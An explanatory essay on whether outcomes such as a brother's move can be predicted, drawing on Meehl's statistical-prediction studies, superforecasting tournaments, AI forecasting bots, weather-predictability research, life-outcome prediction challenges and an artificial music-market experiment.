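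In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl tested whether clinicians used information poorly. He collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same things, such as who would do well in training or return to prison. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in almost all of them.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview with the patient.

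Lewis Goldberg found one reason for this in 1970. He had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from the results of a personality test, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. Each formula reproduced the clinician's ideas about which answers mattered, including the mistaken ones, but most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they were based on. The formulas used no extra information. They were more accurate because they weighted the answers the same way every time, which the clinicians didn't.

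Some of the failure that sceptics point to comes from using information poorly, and scoring the options on paper can remove part of it. Ana could list the things that matter most to her brother, rate each city on each of them separately, and add up the ratings before she forms an overall impression. Meehl also described when to overrule a formula, such as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but you learn that he has just broken his leg. People tend to see such exceptions too often, so Ana should overrule her total only for a reason as clear as a broken leg.

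### Selected and trained forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock supplied some of the sceptic's best evidence. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Without his further findings, political events might have looked close to unpredictable.

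Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year they picked out the most accurate 2% or so, called them *superforecasters* and put them in teams. Most stayed accurate the following year, which they wouldn't have done if they had just been lucky. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

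Training also helped. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a course of about an hour reduced people's error by 6% to 11%. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened. A later analysis of the tournament by Ville Satopää and colleagues found that training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all worked mainly by reducing random inconsistency, much as Goldberg's formulas did.

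These forecasters answered questions about elections, wars and prices, which have public records and clear answers. Nobody has run a similar tournament on questions like whether someone's brother should move. The results still count against the sceptic, because experts' failures had seemed to show a limit on how well anyone could predict world affairs, and volunteers who had taken a short course then exceeded that limit.

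### AI forecasters

Language models have recently caught up with these forecasters. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals competes against a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
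|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging forecasts helps only if enough of them are good.

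In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. *Telling the Future's Tetlock Among the Machines (2026)*, by a forecaster who works with one of the companies involved, compares such wins to exhibition matches because the contest isn't a strict head-to-head test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claims a similar result on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

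People and machines predict with roughly the same accuracy, which might mean that both are near a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* presents Daniel Reeves's case for this. In a 2010 study by Reeves and colleagues, prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% less for cinema takings. The remaining error could be irreducible. The post replies that leagues deliberately match teams evenly to keep results uncertain, so even a large advance in skill looks small there. It gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond the best humans.

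Another sign of a possible limit comes from ForecastBench, which gives forecasters the current market price for some of its questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in a forum post that 442 of the forecasters tested by then had done worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it. These failures aren't independent, because all the forecasters started from the same price and many use similar language models. Telling the Future notes that AI forecasters still can't open some web pages that people can read. As long as that is true, some of their error comes from missing information.

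Most of these questions ask what will happen, but Ana needs to know what will happen *if* her brother moves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems had improved since, but were probably still worse at these questions than superforecasters.

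### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

Weather forecasts have improved for decades. In *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction*, Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet (2015) put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. Satellites supplied missing information, and better models and faster computers made better use of it. Anyone who assumed in 1980 that forecasts could not improve would have underestimated by several days how far ahead weather can be predicted.

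Meteorologists proposed a limit of about two weeks on useful weather forecasts, and had a better argument for it than a record of failure. In Lorenz's version, smaller errors grow faster because small swirls of air change more quickly than large ones. Suppose the first improvement in measurement gives 7 days of useful forecasts, the next adds 3.5 days, the next 1.75, and so on. The total approaches but never passes 14 days, however good the measurements get. This would limit what anyone can know about future weather, which is a much stronger claim than that chaos makes long forecasts take far more resources.

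Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested how far ahead the weather can be predicted using GraphCast, an AI weather model. They started it from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared its forecast with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each of 732 starting times in 2020, which reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. In 61 cases with longer adjustments, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

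Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the starting states, so nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time. They argue that such states exist, and that the atmosphere is therefore predictable on large scales for at least this long. But a starting state chosen with hindsight can also make up for faults in the model. When they started a second model, Pangu-Weather, from the same states, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

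*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, shows how hard it is to tell missing information from poor use of it. When they adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting state, the forecasts improved about as much, so removing the error doesn't show whether the measurements or the model had been wrong. They could partly separate the two by accepting a change to the starting state only when it also improved the second model's forecasts.

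Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI weather models lack the explosive growth of tiny errors on which the two-week limit depends, because their training data leave out the small, fast motions that drive this growth. One version of Pangu-Weather, which moves forward in one-day steps, makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. Another uses one-hour steps, so it has to represent faster changes. Small errors grow much more quickly in it, and its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. A model may therefore forecast well partly because it leaves out detail, and its behaviour may not show where the atmosphere's limit lies.

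The two-week limit is now in doubt, though nobody has beaten it by a wide margin in a real forecast of a particular day's weather. Ignoring detail probably helps in predictions about people too. Ana would gain little by trying to work out whom her brother will meet on the train, and might predict less accurately than if she considered only how often he makes friends.

### Predicting how children's lives go

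The sceptic has better evidence from research on life outcomes. The Fragile Families Challenge used a survey that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used information from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had trouble paying for basic needs. The organisers held back some of the results to score the predictions.

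The best models accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a benchmark that used four variables chosen by an expert. The errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique, and nearly all the teams made large errors on the same children.

This result is much closer to the pattern that would support the sceptic, because the teams used very different methods and reached about the same accuracy. It is evidence against the view that most of the error came from using information poorly. But all the teams had the same data, as in the example where 160 failures raise the probability of a limit to only 67%.

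Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the organisers had happened to choose six unusually unpredictable outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, they predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. For the median outcome, the best model accounted for 3% of the variation. If such an outcome followed a bell curve, the model would correctly predict which of two children would score higher about 56% of the time. For 31% of the outcomes, the models did no better than guessing the average for everyone.

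Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The models accounted for 62% of the variation in height and 53% of the variation in household income. But across all the outcomes, their median gain over a formula with a single variable was only one percentage point. The gain for height was much larger, but a formula that used only the child's sex and height at age 9 did as well as the winning model.

Part of the remaining error comes from the measurements. A teenager who ticks "good" for her health today might tick "very good" tomorrow, and no method could predict that change. Averaging several answers cancels some of this noise, and Cantrell and colleagues found that the models did somewhat better on such combined scores, with a median of 6%, compared with 2% for other outcomes. They used only well-established methods and half of the families, and they leave open how well newer methods would do.

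Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed, and reported the results in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*. They combined the interviews with a standard way of splitting prediction error into parts, and concluded that people should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The version published in 2024 distinguishes between errors a model makes because it has too few examples to learn from and "irreducible" errors, which would remain for any model with the same recorded facts.

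If a grandmother helps a boy with his homework every evening but the survey has no question about her, no model trained on the survey can use that fact. An interviewer could find it out in five minutes, so the information is missing but obtainable. But if the boy's father dies in an accident when the boy is 12, no question asked at age 9 would have revealed it.

Often people could supply the missing information if asked. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study by Sivak and colleagues in which births and adoptions were predicted better from a small survey than from government records on far more people, largely because survey respondents had been asked whether they intended to have children. Ana can likewise ask her brother what he intends, which she couldn't learn from a database of people who moved for work.

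None of these studies measured how well anyone can predict the effect of helping someone. A child's grades at 15 may be close to unpredictable, but anyone can predict that glasses will help a child who can't read the board. That prediction requires foreseeing only one change in her life.

### The same songs in different worlds

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) ran eight copies of the same music market, which researchers can't do with a child's life. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others belonged, without knowing it, to one of the eight copies, or "worlds", and also saw how many people in their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with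 the same songs and no downloads.

Different songs became hits in different worlds. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who chose on their own, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. When the researchers made the download counts more prominent, the results varied more between worlds.

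A simple game shows how this can happen. A player draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red and one blue ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Early draws change the odds of later ones, as early downloads do. After 100 draws, the number of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 101. Someone who knows all the rules can't say at the start which colour will dominate, and would be off by about 29 percentage points if she always guessed that half the balls would be red in the long run. But if 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the urn then holds 9 red balls and 3 blue, and a forecast that 75% will be red in the long run is typically off by only about 12 points.

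The experiment shows that nobody could have predicted all the hits just from the songs and the kind of people who would hear them. This is the most direct evidence here that some error is unavoidable with the knowledge a predictor could realistically have. It doesn't show that prediction would fail with complete knowledge. Each world had different visitors, who arrived in a different order, and a predictor who knew every one of them might have foreseen the result.

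Some of what happens to Ana's brother could work the same way. The first two people he gets on with may introduce him to the next ten, and much the same start might leave him with a lively group of friends or alone. If so, Ana couldn't predict which from any amount of research before he leaves, but she might learn a lot from his first few weeks there.

### Whether "possible in principle" helps anyone

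The sceptic can reply that better forecasts may be possible in principle, but Ana can't consult an all-knowing predictor before Friday. On this view, if people who help others keep misjudging the effects, she should treat the effects of her own help as unpredictable.

The sceptic is right that Ana gains no guidance from knowing that prediction would be possible with complete knowledge. But most of the improvements described here were possible in practice. Clinicians could have used Meehl's formulas in 1954, the volunteers' training took about an hour, and anyone can ask a person what he intends. Ana needs to know how accurate she can become by Friday, and the general record of failure gives her only a starting point for estimating this.

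If she knows where the error comes from, she also knows what to do about it. If she lacks information, she should ask her brother and call people at the company. If she has the facts but her opinion changes every evening, she should write down separate ratings and add them up. If the outcome depends on unforeseeable luck, more research won't help, and she would do better to keep a room free for him. Someone who blamed every failure on unpredictability would keep the room free but skip the calls, even when they could improve the prediction.

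The sceptic's advice can be good even when the argument for it is bad, because weak forecasts are almost useless where acting usually does harm. But they are worth using where acting helps about as often as it harms.

### What would support a claim of impossibility

Showing that nobody can *now* predict some effect requires a fair test of the best current forecasters. They should record their predictions in advance, on cases that weren't used to develop their methods, and researchers should compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between predictions and outcomes at the usual significance threshold, researchers need about 85 cases. For a correlation of 0.1 they need about 780, so a few memorable disasters are too small a sample to show that accuracy is zero.

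A charity could test its advisers' forecasts of the effects of its help by randomly dividing applicants into two halves. It would use the forecasts to decide whom to help in one half, and follow a fixed rule, such as helping everyone, in the other. If the first half did no better on average in a large enough trial, the forecasts would have no practical value to the charity, even if the advisers could explain each one.

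To show that an effect is unpredictable with obtainable knowledge, the sceptic would need evidence that accuracy levels off as researchers try new methods, larger samples and new kinds of information, including what people say when asked. One tournament on one dataset can't show this. Ideally, researchers would also repeat the process from the same starting point, as in the music experiment, and find that the results varied about as much as the remaining errors. Studies of children's lives have partly tested whether new methods help, but they have hardly begun to test new kinds of information, and researchers can't repeat a childhood.

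Human mistakes cannot show that prediction is impossible for a predictor with complete knowledge, because the people who made them knew far less. Showing that would require an argument from physics or logic, such as the proofs about people who set out to defy a forecast.
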